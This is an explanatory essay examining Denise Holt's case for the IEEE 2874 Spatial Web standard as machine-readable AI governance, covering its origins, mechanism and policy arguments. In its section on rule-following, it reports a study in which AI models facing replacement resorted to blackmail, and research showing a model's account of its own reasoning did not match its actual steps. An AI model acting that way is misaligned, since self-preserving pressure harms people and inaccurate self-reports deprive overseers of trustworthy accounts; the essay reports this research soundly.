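# Denise Holt's case for the IEEE Spatial Web standard as infrastructure for AI governance

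## Denise Holt and the origins of the standard

Denise Holt is an American technology educator and entrepreneur who argues that societies should govern AI systems through rules built into a shared network, instead of relying only on rules for the companies that make them. The network would hold laws, permissions and limits in a form that software can read, and an AI agent would check them before acting. Holt wants to use the Spatial Web for this, a network defined by the technical standard IEEE 2874-2025. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional body behind the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards, approved the standard in May 2025.

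The Spatial Web is a proposed layer on top of today's internet. It would describe people, places, devices and software agents in a common format and give each a location and a set of permissions. Hyperspace Modeling Language (HSML) is the language for writing those descriptions, and Hyperspace Transaction Protocol (HSTP) is the set of rules computers follow to exchange and act on them. The magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in the blog post *Spatial Web standard 2025* (2025), compares HSML to nouns and verbs, and HSTP to grammar. A third component, the Universal Domain Graph, is the directory of everything on the network.

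VERSES, an AI company that Gabriel René and Dan Mapes co-founded, originated HSML and HSTP. The Spatial Web Foundation, a non-profit, wrote the base document for the standard and promotes it. The same people have run both organisations. Mapes is founder and director of the foundation and founder and former president of VERSES, according to LA SIGGRAPH's *Dan Mapes for 2026 Vice-Chair*. René was the foundation's executive director in 2021 and chief executive of VERSES in July 2025. He also co-wrote the *Spectrum* article, according to TechIntelPro's *VERSES AI Showcases Spatial Web in IEEE Spectrum* (2025), so that article came from inside the project too.

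Holt usually presents the Spatial Web together with active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whom VERSES appointed chief scientist. In this theory, an agent acts to reduce the mismatch between its model of the world and what it senses. An animal that expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or move into the sun. Friston (2024) offers the theory as an account of how sentient creatures behave, and VERSES builds software based on it. The standard does not depend on the theory; IEEE's abstract refers to AI systems in general.

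### Holt's work and interests

Holt first wrote about the subject at length in *Spatial Web Demands a New Protocol* (2022), a four-part series. Governance was then a smaller part of her case. In the fourth part, on the technology site HackerNoon, she argued mainly that the older internet protocols were too limited for smart devices, augmented reality and distributed ledgers, and that 5G and satellite internet had made the network fast enough for something new. She also said that a core internet standard must be non-commercial, owned by no company, overseen by a committee and changed only by consensus.

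On 23 June 2023 Holt gave a talk to the Active Inference Institute, an open-science group, on how active inference and the Spatial Web fit together. Zenodo, a public repository, hosts a transcript of the livestream, *Active Inference AI & the Spatial Web* (2023), and lists it as a presentation. AIX Global Innovations' *Who is Denise Holt?*, a biography on Holt's company site, calls it a citable preprint and the first academic record of its kind. The transcript can be cited, but it is not a research paper.

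Holt's work came to centre on teaching. She hosts the Spatial Web AI Podcast, has run monthly public sessions since January 2024, and created a seven-course executive certificate in active inference and Spatial Web technologies. The podcast notes on Castbox direct listeners to the courses. Holt also describes herself as a voting member of the IEEE working group that developed the standard. IEEE's public page on the standard names no member of the group except its chair, so it neither confirms her membership nor shows what she contributed.

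These roles give Holt an interest in promoting the standard. SXSW's *Denise Holt*, a speaker biography for the 2025 festival, lists her as an adviser to VERSES, and wider use of the standard would raise demand for the training she sells. Her newsletter posts from this period read as advocacy. In December 2024 she ran the headline "VERSES AI Crushes OpenAI o1 in Head to Head Competition". Two months earlier she had predicted that active inference would displace large language models within the coming year as the most efficient and reliable form of AI, which did not happen.

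By 2026 Holt's company, now called AIX Global Innovations, was marketing Seed IQ, software for controlling many autonomous agents at once. Sidestack's *AIX Global Innovations & Seed IQ* lists the newsletter once called *Spatial Web AI* under the product's name. The standard has become less prominent on the company's site. AIX Global Innovations' *Insights + Analysis + Publications* presents five pieces, on subjects such as supply chains and quantum computing, and the summaries mention neither the standard nor the Spatial Web. They use "governance" to mean keeping a running system stable rather than making it obey a law. The company also advertises that Seed IQ's agents stay aligned "without central control or symbolic loops", whereas the standard relies on explicit, written descriptions of rules. The standard could set limits and Seed IQ could steer agents within them, but the summaries do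 not make that case. A line in the 2026 version of AIX Global Innovations' *Who is Denise Holt?* still cites the working group and calls the standard the internet's third foundational protocol.

### From project request to approval

A group that wants to write an IEEE standard first files a project authorization request, or PAR. Holt dates the Spatial Web Foundation's request to 11 August 2020 and its approval to 24 September 2020. *21-Sep_2020 IEEE-SA NesCom Recommendations* (Jeong and Seo, 2020) reproduces the committee's list for that month, which is consistent with her account of the approval. The list includes P2874, as the project was then called, among the new projects, with permission to run until December 2024.

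The working group launched on 21 July 2021. Three weeks later, the Spatial Web Foundation's press release *Global Standards Organizations Collaborate On Governance and Interoperability Standards* (2021) invited privacy advocates, ethicists, policymakers and device makers to join. It credited IEEE as its source and listed a VERSES press contact.

IEEE's page for the finished standard gives a project-approval date of 26 September 2024, four years later than Holt's. Both dates are right, because the page evidently shows the latest approval and Holt gives the first. On that day in 2024, the Standards Board approved a change to the existing project, P2874, which IEEE SA (2024), the institute's standards association, lists under "Modified PARs". A month later, IEEE SA (2024) recorded in its minutes a recommendation to extend the project to 31 December 2025 because the original approval was about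 to expire.

The committee recommendation in IEEE SA (2024) does not state what the 2024 modification changed, but the project's published scope strongly suggests that it changed the standard from a description of a protocol to a reference model. The original scope, which StandICT.eu's *Standard Spatial Web Protocol Architecture and Governance* preserves, begins by stating that the standard will describe HSTP, a protocol for connecting hardware and software. It mentions AI systems only as one kind of software among several, and the request gave the standard's purpose as access control, security and rights management for connected devices. The working group's IEEE page, last edited eleven days after the board approved the modification, instead describes a "reference model" that sets requirements for implementation specifications "to be developed".

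A protocol specification tells a programmer exactly which messages to send and how to answer them, while a reference model names the parts a system must have and the minimum each must do, and leaves the detail to later documents. IEEE's abstract of the finished standard still follows the wording of the 2020 request, so someone who reads only the abstract will expect a more complete protocol than the scope describes. *IEEE Spatial Web Standard Approved*, an explanatory page on the standard, reports that implementation standards for HSML, HSTP and three other components were still under development after approval. For governance, which Holt's thesis depends on, the page describes a planned "recommended practice", a type of IEEE document that advises more than it requires.

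The working group voted on the standard before the IEEE SA Standards Board did. VERSES announced the successful ballot in an undated post, *Spatial Web Standards Approval*, which gave no vote count and said the group still had to address comments from voters who had not approved. The text that went forward was a March 2025 draft, which MyStandards' *IEEE Approved Draft Standard for Spatial Web Protocol, Architecture and Governance* (2025) lists at 170 pages. IEEE SA (2025) dates the Standards Board's approval to 28 May 2025, though Holt mistakenly gives 29 May.

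### Who wrote it

The finished text is "identical in content" to the base document that the Spatial Web Foundation supplied, according to IEEE (2025). The same page lists Gabriel René as chair of the working group. The vice-chair, George Percivall, was a fellow of the foundation. VERSES has told its own audience that it was instrumental in defining the standard and getting it approved, and René has said that the standard will make it easier to connect the company's product, Genius, to other devices.

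The arrangement strains one of the principles that IEEE (2022) sets out for its standards work, that "no party dominates or guides the process", although organisations often bring finished drafts to standards bodies and companies often send their own engineers to work on them. The identical text also doesn't prove that the working group changed nothing, because the foundation could have revised its document in step with the group's comments. The arrangement also fits poorly with Holt's own conditions from 2022. No company owns the standard, and a committee oversaw it, but the head of the company with the most to gain chaired that committee. A developer posting in *IEEE P2874 Spatial web 3.0*, a thread on a graphics programmers' forum, noticed a smaller example. The foundation says on its site that no single company owns the Spatial Web, but in a footnote there it claims "Spatial Web" as its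 own trademark. The trademark doesn't cover the technology, but it gives the foundation a say over who may use the name.

### What IEEE approval certifies

Approval means that a proposal has been through an open working group, a ballot, a response to objections and a final review by IEEE's Standards Board. In the legal notice printed in its standards, IEEE states that it "does not independently evaluate, test, or verify" the information they contain, and that their use is "wholly voluntary". In another version of the notice, IEEE disclaims any warranty of fitness for a purpose. So approval does not oblige AI developers to adopt the standard, and it gives regulators no evidence that the technology works or that an agent built on it would be safe or law-abiding.

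The decision itself was also routine. The board approved 19 new standards on 28 May 2025, including one for the docking ports of intelligent washing machines and cleaning robots.

Holt and VERSES have claimed a higher status for the project. The 2021 press release invited people to take part in "what may be considered a public imperative". By 2022 Holt was writing that IEEE had declared the standard a public imperative, "the highest designation". VERSES later also said that IEEE had designated it a public imperative, and compared it with work on telecommunications and nuclear energy. The 2020 committee list shows no such rank. It places P2874 between a guide to knowledge graphs for electric power and a benchmark for AI servers, with the same recommendation as its neighbours. As people repeated the press release's tentative phrase, they seem to have begun presenting it as an official title.

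### The "third foundational protocol"

Holt's best-known description of the standard is that it is the third foundational protocol of the internet, after TCP/IP, which moves data between computers, and HTTP, which delivers web pages. The 2022 series placed TCP/IP in the 1970s, HTTP in the early 1990s, and HSTP next, each adding a layer without replacing the last. Holt's 2025 biography says "third official foundational protocol", and the 2026 version says that the standard "is now recognized" as such. Others in the project describe it similarly. In the Spatial Web Foundation (2025) announcement of the approval, the foundation's director of operations, Bastiaan den Braber, called the event "akin to the launch of TCP/IP". Outside the project, *The Internet Gave Every Document a Voice* (Tarawneh, 2026), an article for the consultancy Crowe, presents the same description as fact.

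No standards body keeps an official list of foundational protocols for the standard to join. A list of only TCP/IP and HTTP, the two protocols Holt names, would leave out the Domain Name System, which turns names into network addresses, and the encryption that protects almost every web page. IEEE did not standardise TCP/IP or HTTP. In 1974, Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published the design that became TCP/IP, and the US Defense Department paid for its development. Engineers built and tested working versions before the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, switched to it on 1 January 1983. Tim Berners-Lee wrote HTTP, along with a working browser and server, at the physics laboratory CERN around 1990. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the open body that now maintains both protocols, published its first HTTP specification in 1996. Millions of people were already using the web by then, and the specification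 largely described what existing software did.

In both cases, use came before formal standing. IEEE 2874, by contrast, was formally approved while most of the specifications developers would need were still unwritten. Holt's lineage captures the ambition for HSTP, which is meant to build on the older protocols much as HTTP built on TCP/IP. But it is wrong about what happened in May 2025, when IEEE approved an architecture that could become foundational if enough people build on it.

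## How the standard would make law, permissions and oversight machine-readable

Most software keeps its rules inside its own code. A company that wants its delivery robots to stay out of a building writes the restriction into the robots' program, where the building's owner cannot see or change it. The Spatial Web would put such rules in a shared description that any machine on the network could read. *The Spatial Web as a Knowledge Graph*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, gives this as a main reason for HSML. A knowledge graph is a database of things and the relations between them. Most knowledge graphs hold facts, and HSML would add actions, authority and constraints.

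The IEEE P2874 Working Group's slides on the draft standard, *Spatial Web Protocol, Architecture and Governance*, are the fullest public account of the mechanism. IEEE's abstract of the approved text confirms several of the main parts, including credentials that control access to devices and places, and a contracting language that people and machines can read. The abstract does not mention norms or the slides' methods of "filtering" and "modulating" activities, so the final wording on those may differ.

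### A robot at a hospital door

Take an invented example. A robot has to carry medicine along a hospital corridor to a ward, and three rules apply:

- The hospital admits only robots with a medical delivery licence, and limits them to 1 metre per second.
- The city requires delivery robots to record video whenever they move through a public building, so that investigators can reconstruct accidents.
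- National law forbids anyone to film patients without their consent.

Patients use the corridor, so the robot cannot obey both the city and the national law.

Everything involved first needs an identity as a domain. The working group sorts domains into six types: geographic, concept, organisation, agent, person and thing. The corridor is a geographic domain, the hospital an organisation, the robot an agent and the medicine a thing. Each has a Spatial Web Identifier (SWID), defined in the Spatial Web Foundation's *Spatial Web Identifiers (SWIDs) and SWID Documents Implementation Specification* (2025). SWIDs use an existing World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) format that lets the holder of an identifier prove control of it with a cryptographic key. The robot's SWID leads to a document that contains the robot's public key and at least one HSTP address where other computers can reach it.

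The robot's owner may also register it with a designated authority, which returns a signed credential showing that the robot belongs to a particular domain. Registration is optional, and the foundation expects most identifiers never to appear in a central registry. The hospital could turn away any robot without a membership credential, but it could not rely on a registry to list every robot in the city.

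The Universal Domain Graph records how the domains relate. The corridor is in the hospital, the hospital is in the city and the city is in the country, and a computer can follow those links upward to find the rules that apply. The Spatial Web Foundation's *Request for Information on the National Digital Twins R&D Strategic Plan*, a 2024 reply to a US government consultation, estimates that the graph would eventually hold about 10<sup>14</sup> entries. The foundation based this figure partly on dividing the Earth's surface into cells at the scale of a decimetre. Covering the whole surface with ten-centimetre squares would take about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> of them, roughly 500 times the estimate, so the foundation seems to have assumed that most squares would never get an entry. It said that more research was needed into feasible ways of storing and searching a graph of even 10<sup>14</sup> entries.

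Next, a domain authority sets the norms for its domain. The hospital is the authority for the corridor, so it writes the licence rule and the speed limit. It does not have to copy the other two rules because, according to the foundation, domains are nested and each one inherits the rules above it.

The robot then presents its licence, a credential signed by its issuer. The hospital's computer checks the signature and expiry date, and the robot proposes an activity. HSML describes an activity by its preconditions and consequences. Here, the preconditions are a valid licence, a clear corridor and a speed of no more than 1 metre per second. The consequences include the medicine reaching the ward and the creation of a video of patients. If the description includes the video, the computer can find the privacy problem before the robot moves.

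### Filtering, modulation and conflicting laws

The IEEE P2874 Working Group gives a domain authority two ways to control a proposed activity. One is filtering, in which the authority allows the activity, prohibits it or requests changes. If the robot's proposed speed is 1.5 metres per second, the hospital's computer can request a lower one. A filter can also apply to a whole class of activities, such as all robot deliveries at night.

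In modulation, the authority replaces the activity with a more detailed version that it has approved. For example, the hospital might send the robot through a service tunnel that patients never use, where it can record video without filming them. Both sides can state in advance which changes they will require or accept, so their computers could settle routine cases without human involvement.

If there is no tunnel, the legal conflict remains. The working group wants the architecture to represent conflicts between levels of rules, and wants norms to be validated in much the same way as activities. Checking the city's video rule when it was first published might therefore have exposed the conflict before any robot reached the door.

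Finding a conflict between rules does not resolve it. Computer scientists have formal systems for working out what a set of rules requires, permits or forbids, and the working group notes that developers could use them to implement HSML. The group does not choose one, and the choice would affect what the robot does. In standard deontic logic, the textbook system for reasoning about duties, a duty to film and a duty not to film contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Other systems rank the rules so that one overrides the other, but somebody has to supply the ranking.

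A rule that the higher level of government always wins would be easy to program but sometimes legally wrong. The national privacy law might exempt recordings that another law requires for safety, so the robot could film. Or the city may have had no power to make its rule. A person or body with legal authority has to decide. The city council could exempt hospitals, the national privacy regulator could issue an interpretation, or a court could rule. Until then, the hospital's safest choice is to refuse the robot and send a porter. The text of the slides sets no such default and names nobody for the system to alert.

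Once the hospital approves a version of the trip, a contract makes it specific. The general activity leaves the robot, passage and time as free variables, or blanks. The contract fills them in with robot 12, the service tunnel, and Tuesday between 14:00 and 14:10. The permission does not cover any other robot or time.

HSTP then carries a message describing the change the parties want, such as opening the tunnel door. The working group calls the protocol "transport agnostic", meaning its messages can travel over different underlying systems.

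A door lock that opens only for a valid contract can physically keep a robot out, whatever the robot's software does. Once the robot is inside, whether it obeys the speed limit depends on its own controls. The working group acknowledges this dependence when it lists "self-regulation of autonomous agents" as one of two ways governance would make agents safe. The other, regulation through norms, contracts and credentials, also relies on agents being able to reason about the rules.

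### Where people come in

In this design, people have most of their influence before and after the robot acts. Beforehand, they write the rules and issue the licences. The Spatial Web Foundation also gives them the jobs of checking the code that AI produces from existing legal text and choosing how much autonomy to allow an AI system in a particular domain. Afterwards, they can read what the IEEE P2874 Working Group calls a "record of chain-of-responsibility, chain-of-failure". If the robot hits a trolley, an investigator should be able to find out who licensed the robot and which version of the trip the hospital approved.

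People should also be able to withdraw a permission, but the Spatial Web Foundation's identifier specification does not describe how to revoke a credential. Its sample membership credential runs from July 2025 to August 2034 and omits the optional status field that W3C's format provides for revocation. If the hospital learned in 2027 that robot 12 had faulty brakes, it would need some other mechanism, such as a new rule barring that robot, to override a credential valid for another seven years.

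Neither the text of the slides nor IEEE's abstract requires a person to approve an activity as it happens or provides a way to stop one already under way, though the full standard may say more. One of the working group's guiding principles, "real-time, permission-driven validation", calls for checks on users, assets and spaces but not for a human reviewer.

A hospital could itself add live approval by requiring a nurse's signed consent before every trip. An emergency stop would be harder to add, because a check before departure can't stop a robot that is already moving. The robot's controller would have to obey a stop command at any moment. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure, but a robot could pass every check in the hospital example without having one.

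The working group defines a domain authority as "an entity" with the right credential, and a person as a special subtype of agent. An AI system could therefore act as a domain authority if somebody gave it that credential. Reserving the role for people would require a further rule.

Holt claims that machines could read and check laws, permissions and human authority. The design supports this where people use their authority by making rules and granting licences. But if "human governance" means that a person watches important decisions and can halt them, the public descriptions do not show that the standard provides it. The foundation claimed more than the described mechanism supports when it told the US government that these standards, if adopted globally, could let people "steer AI systems, even those that exceed human-level intelligence". Steering usually involves correcting a system while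 it is operating, and most of the human control here comes before the system acts.

### Where the design could fail

The most obvious weakness is that an agent can stay outside the network. A robot without a SWID can still go through an ordinary open door, and a software agent can use websites and services that don't require an HSTP contract. The foundation's answer is wide adoption, but other organisations are working on parts of the same problem. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes work on identity, authorisation and discovery for AI systems across many standards bodies and industry groups. Flanagan found less direct duplication between two of those bodies, W3C and the Internet Engineering Task Force, than one might expect.

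The Spatial Web could therefore work alongside other standards. SWIDs build on W3C's format, so an agent can use an identifier it already has if the identifier's document lists an HSTP address. An agent with a valid identity under another scheme but no HSTP address would still be unreachable.

False sensor data can make the check fail even when every agent takes part. If the hospital's camera has a blind spot, the computer may confirm that the corridor is clear while a patient is standing in it. Better descriptions of data would only partly solve this problem. The Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), which sets standards for location data, wants published datasets to state their units, coordinate systems and origins in a form that AI agents can use. This would make a robot less likely to mistake feet for metres and let an investigator trace a bad reading to its source, but it wouldn't correct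 the reading.

The Spatial Web Foundation responds by measuring uncertainty. With VERSES, it has developed what it calls factor graph document databases, which update their entries by probabilistic inference and estimate how uncertain the relations between entries are. Such a database might estimate a 90% chance that the corridor is clear. The hospital would still have to decide whether 90% is good enough, and the estimate could be wrong if the database had no record of the blind spot. The foundation said in 2024 that the method needed further research to validate it.

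Credentials have a similar limit. A valid signature shows who issued the robot's licence, but not whether the issuer tested the brakes, so a careless issuer could sign licences for many unsafe robots. At registration, the robot's owner "may" have to prove control of the identifier's key, which means a registry can skip that check. The foundation proposes to simulate an agent's activities in a digital twin, a computer model of a real place or system, before anyone grants the agent credentials for real-world use. Simulation could catch a robot that turns corners too fast, but it is less likely to catch a fault that the model leaves out. Someone also still has to decide who may issue licences.

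Rules that need judgement are the hardest case for Holt's thesis, because so much law consists of them. A computer can compare a speed with a limit, but it is much harder to write a test for whether a robot took reasonable care, or whether a delivery was urgent enough to justify entering a restricted ward. The foundation suggests that AI could process the existing legal text, people could check the result for accuracy, and large simulations could then test whether the code represents the law.

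The simulations would be good at finding odd results, such as a speed rule that stops robots from leaving a burning building. They cannot establish what "reasonable" means, because programmers have to choose a meaning before the simulation can run. The foundation also hopes that the simulations will recommend adjustments and eventually become "a self learning and improving system". The software would then propose changes to the rules as well as record them, and its version of the rules could diverge from the law if no legislature or regulator had to approve the changes. The foundation said that representing laws accurately still needed research and development.

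### What developers can build from

IEEE approved the overall architecture, and its published scope leaves the detail to later specifications. The sponsors' announcements make the work sound more finished than it is. In June 2025 the Spatial Web Foundation said that IEEE had "officially ratified" HSML and HSTP, and VERSES also described them as approved standards.

George Percivall, the working group's vice-chair, says those specifications would cover HSML, HSTP, the Universal Domain Graph, architectures for particular domains, and a framework for developing agents. The recommended practice planned for governance would use "should" where a standard uses "shall". A company could therefore treat its guidance on conflicting rules or human oversight as advice, unless a law or contract made it binding.

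IEEE's public records show little sign of these follow-up documents. In December 2025 IEEE's page for the standard listed no other active projects for the working group, and in February 2026 the group's IEEE calendar showed no upcoming events. Galpin (2026), in *The IEEE Computer Society Standards Activity Newsletter*, listed the society's newly authorised projects in May. None was for HSML, HSTP or Spatial Web governance, and the two from the AI committee that had overseen the Spatial Web standard were on AI terminology and the labelling of power-line images. The newsletter covers only one round of approvals, and a project could have started since. The foundation can also write specifications itself and bring them to IEEE later, as it did with the original text.

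The Spatial Web Foundation has begun to publish its own specifications. Its identifier specification of September 2025 is labelled version 0.1. A companion, *The did:swid DID Method* (2025), is labelled "Editors Draft" and has "XXX" where the publication date should be. Together they cover how to name an entity, find its HSTP address and register it as a member of a domain, but not how to write a norm or check an activity against one. The sample credential has a field for the holder's "abilities", where a reader might look for what the robot may do, but it contains only an ellipsis.

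A hospital trying the system on this basis could give its robot an identifier and a membership credential. It would need further specifications or its suppliers' own designs for the rest, including the format of the privacy rule and the message that opens the door. Two suppliers could both follow the architecture but make different choices, and their robots might then be unable to read each other's rules.

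## The 2023 report and Holt's argument to policymakers

In July 2023, almost two years before IEEE approved the Spatial Web standard, VERSES, the Spatial Web Foundation and the law firm Dentons published an 80-page report, "The Future of Global AI Governance". It calls on governments to adopt socio-technical standards, which set social requirements such as accountability alongside technical ones. Holt wrote an article about the report the day it came out, explaining why she would regulate AI systems rather than the companies that make them.

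Dentons' support for the idea became more cautious before publication. On 5 June 2023, VERSES (2023) announced the report as "The Road to Autonomy", due on 8 June. The announcement quoted Dentons partner Peter Stockburger, who said the approach "seems to be a very pragmatic and appealing way forward". In an update on 6 June, VERSES removed the exact release date and replaced the endorsement with Stockburger's hope that the report would offer "a new way of thinking about AI regulation". VERSES did not explain the change. Stockburger himself later argued for the approach in public.

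### What the report proposes

*The Future of Global AI Governance*, VERSES's summary of the report, describes two existing paths to regulation. VERSES argues that a market-led path risks a "winner-takes-all" outcome that concentrates power, while governments legislate too slowly and produce a patchwork of conflicting rules. It also argues that both paths deal with the developers and deployers of AI but overlook the systems, which might one day regulate themselves.

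The proposed remedy is the Spatial Web standard. VERSES expects it to provide shared descriptions and permission checks and to make AI decisions explainable, and says it also addresses human rights and well-being. Philippe Sayegh, VERSES's chief adoption officer, is more careful in his slide deck *The Future of AI and AI Governance in an Autonomous World* (Sayegh, 2023). He credits the guidance on human rights to a separate family of IEEE standards, the P7000 series, which he says "informed" the Spatial Web work. A working group can draw on such guidance without writing any testable human-rights requirements.

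The report also proposes a rating system called AIRS for autonomous intelligent systems, such as drones that plan their own routes. AIRS would rank each system by intelligence and autonomy, and policymakers would use the rank to decide how to govern it. VERSES's *The Future of Global AI Governance Webinar Series*, an account of an online event, describes a scale of intelligence from narrow AI to superintelligence and a range of governance from centralised to distributed.

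VERSES's public summaries of AIRS do not name the steps in between. The company has promoted a five-level scale elsewhere, including in Visual Capitalist's *The Evolution of Intelligence*, an article it sponsored, and AIRS may use the same levels:

- **Systemic:** the system maps inputs to outputs, as most current AI does.
- **Sentient:** the system uses active inference in its most basic form.
- **Sophisticated:** it can also reason about possible futures and about what would have happened otherwise.
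- **Sympathetic:** it can take a human's perspective and act considerately.
- **Shared:** many such agents form a collective intelligence with people.

If AIRS does use this scale, it favours VERSES, which defines the second level by the technique it sells. A language model could get much better at law or medicine and still remain at the lowest level. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, avoids this problem with a scale that compares AI with human skills in nine areas, including language, vision and problem solving, whatever method the system uses.

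Any rating system would also depend on information from developers. For *Classifying AI Systems*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked people to classify AI systems under different frameworks. People rated autonomy more consistently when the levels had descriptive labels such as "perception", "decision" and "action" instead of "low", "medium" and "high". They also needed more information about the systems' technical characteristics than is typically available. To assign AIRS ratings, a regulator would probably still have to regulate developers by requiring them to disclose this information.

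Deciding how much freedom to give a highly rated system is also difficult. Sayegh says that new governance frameworks, some of them less centralised, will be "unlocked" as AI gains intelligence, autonomy and trust. But an intelligent system is not necessarily trustworthy, and a very capable system that pursues the wrong goal needs more supervision than a weak one. AIRS would have to measure trust separately from intelligence, and the public summaries do not explain how.

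### The Prometheus Project

The report ends by proposing a global regulatory sandbox called the Prometheus Project. A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting where companies and governments can try out a technology and the rules for it. Stockburger described the project when he testified to Georgia state senators in November 2023 (The Current, 2023). A legislator would draft a law, and the sandbox would simulate it a million times or more on a digital twin of a city. The simulations might show, for example, that a traffic rule usually led to an accident because drivers at one junction kept turning left without a protected signal. The legislator could then fix the rule before it passed.

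VERSES wrote in its summary that the partners were "announcing the formation" of the sandbox. There is no public sign that it opened. In a long update to investors later in 2023, VERSES listed its standards work, its government contacts and its promotion of the report, but did not mention Prometheus.

### Holt's argument

Holt's article, on HackerNoon, combines the report's case with her own. Her argument has four premises:

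1. Machine-learning models are "black boxes", so a law that makes developers explain their outputs demands the impossible.
2. Fines and other punishments influence people but would not affect a self-governing machine.
3. Countries differ in their laws, cultures and values, so their AI rules diverge and no single law would suit everyone.
4. A machine that only recognises patterns cannot interpret or obey laws.

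Holt concludes that people should encode the rules directly in AI systems, using active inference and the Spatial Web. She adds that the framework "already exists" and has been tested with great success. In July 2023 the standard was an unapproved draft, and the test she meant was an EU-funded drone project.

### Explaining and auditing a black box

Holt is right that nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches an answer, but researchers can explain parts of the process. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced some of the internal steps in one of the company's models. When the model added two numbers, one pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the standard method of carrying the one, which did not match the steps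 the researchers had traced.

Regulators can also audit a system without a complete explanation of how it works. They can test what it does, read its logs and check how the company trained it. The EU's AI Act takes this approach. It requires providers of high-risk systems to document them, make them record events, and give users enough information to interpret the output, but it does not require providers to explain every calculation.

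Holt quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as evidence that compliance may be impossible. Altman said in May 2023 that the company would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the proposed Act. He withdrew the threat within days, two months before Holt's article appeared. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and OpenAI still operates there.

VERSES's answer to opacity is an agent that can inspect its own reasoning and report on it. According to Sayegh, developers label the agent's beliefs in HSML so that people can read them, and they give the agent access to its own decision process. The labels would help, since an auditor can check a belief like "wind speed is below the limit" against a weather station. The agent's self-reports should be treated with the same scepticism as the language model's account of its arithmetic. Holt herself calls the architecture "proposed",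 and a proposal doesn't show that it produces accurate explanations in large systems.

### Deterring the people behind the machine

AI law imposes fines on people and companies, not on machines, which fines do not deter. Under the AI Act, a company that uses AI for a banned purpose can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The company can respond by retraining, restricting or withdrawing the model. Holt writes that "the act of correcting a machine occurs within the code", and it is usually the company that can change the code.

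VERSES and Stockburger reply that this will stop working as AI becomes more autonomous. Stockburger told the Georgia senators that traditional lawmaking "will hit a ceiling", though perhaps not that year or the next. According to Capitol Beat, he accepted that frameworks requiring AI to be safe, transparent and fair would probably work in the short run.

The reply is partly persuasive where no responsible company exists. Someone could download a model, run it anonymously and disappear, leaving nobody to fine. A network that refused service to agents without credentials could limit the damage, but only if the state made joining compulsory. Stockburger suggested that Georgia do this by banning any AI that did not use the protocol. Georgia would have to enforce the ban against the people who ran or hosted the AI, presumably with penalties, so his plan needs the kind of law that Holt's article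 treats as inadequate.

The report's promoters took a similar position in their second webinar. VERSES's *The Future of Global AI Governance Webinar Series, Part 2* records that the speakers agreed that technologies with global implications need licensing. They discussed an authority that would regulate producers by tracking and certifying the production and distribution of AI, and they compared it with the US aviation regulator.

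### Whose rule goes into the code

The evidence for diverging national rules is good, and it comes from organisations with no stake in the Spatial Web. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) describes national efforts as multiplying while global and regional coordination "remains limited and uneven". The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) makes a similar diagnosis and argues that international standards can help bridge the differences. If several governments accept the same standard as a way to meet their separate laws, a company can build one product for all of them. At an event described in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution reported that standards ranked as the top priority for global AI collaboration, above ethical alignment and safety.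 These arguments support standards in general, and governments could choose ones other than the Spatial Web standard.

Even with a common language for rules, someone has to decide which rules to write. Mike Dugan, one of the Georgia senators, raised this problem at the hearing when he asked, "if we do ethics based off governance, whose governance?" Stockburger answered that every state could set its own limits. Georgia might admit only simple AI and California might allow more, but systems from both states could still communicate.

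That works reasonably well for a robot or drone, which is in one place at a time, but less well for a chatbot that runs on a server in California, advises a user in Georgia and draws on data about someone in France. All three governments may claim authority, and HSML could record their claims without resolving the conflict between them.

Encoding a law can also mean deciding what it requires. Holt quotes the report's claim that drones can automatically follow even rules that "inherently contain ambiguities", such as an instruction to fly safely. According to the report, HSML can also identify an ambiguous law and alert lawmakers. Somebody still has to choose a meaning, as with reasonable care in the hospital. Stockburger acknowledged this difficulty in the second webinar, noting that courts settle the meaning of phrases like "reasonably safe" case by case.

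Holt contrasts her approach with the AI Act, whose risk categories she calls "arbitrary". The Act mostly sorts systems by use, so software that screens job applicants faces stricter duties than a spam filter. This can make more sense than ranking systems by intelligence, because a simple program that wrongly denies people benefits may do more harm than an advanced one that plays chess. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards, and a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. IEEE 2874 does not have that status, but the Act shows that a government can regulate companies and use technical standards at the same time.

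### Can learned models follow rules?

Holt's claim that pattern-recognising machines cannot follow laws was too strong. Language models now follow many written instructions, including ones they have never seen before. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked models to write a business report while following up to 500 simple instructions, each to include a particular word. The best model followed 68% of them when given all 500. Newer models are considerably more capable, but that rate of compliance would be dangerous in a drone that had to obey aviation law.

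The more worrying failures occur when a model understands a rule and breaks it. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, Lynch and colleagues gave models control of email accounts at fictional companies. Some models learned that an executive planned to replace them and responded with blackmail. Explicit instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not stop it. The scenarios were artificial and left the models few other options, so they do not show how often this happens in practice, but they are evidence that stating a rule in words does not guarantee a model will obey it.

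This evidence supports part of Holt's conclusion. If a model may break a rule it understands, it makes sense to put a check outside the model, like the hospital's door lock. The evidence gives less support to encoding rules inside the agent, because an agent can ignore a rule written in HSML just as it can ignore one written in English.

VERSES's own method also weakens the claim that pattern recognition is useless for law. In the second webinar, the speakers said they convert legal text into HSML by first using parsing and "pattern recognition" to pick out the times, places, users and activities in a law.

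### Does the standard need active inference?

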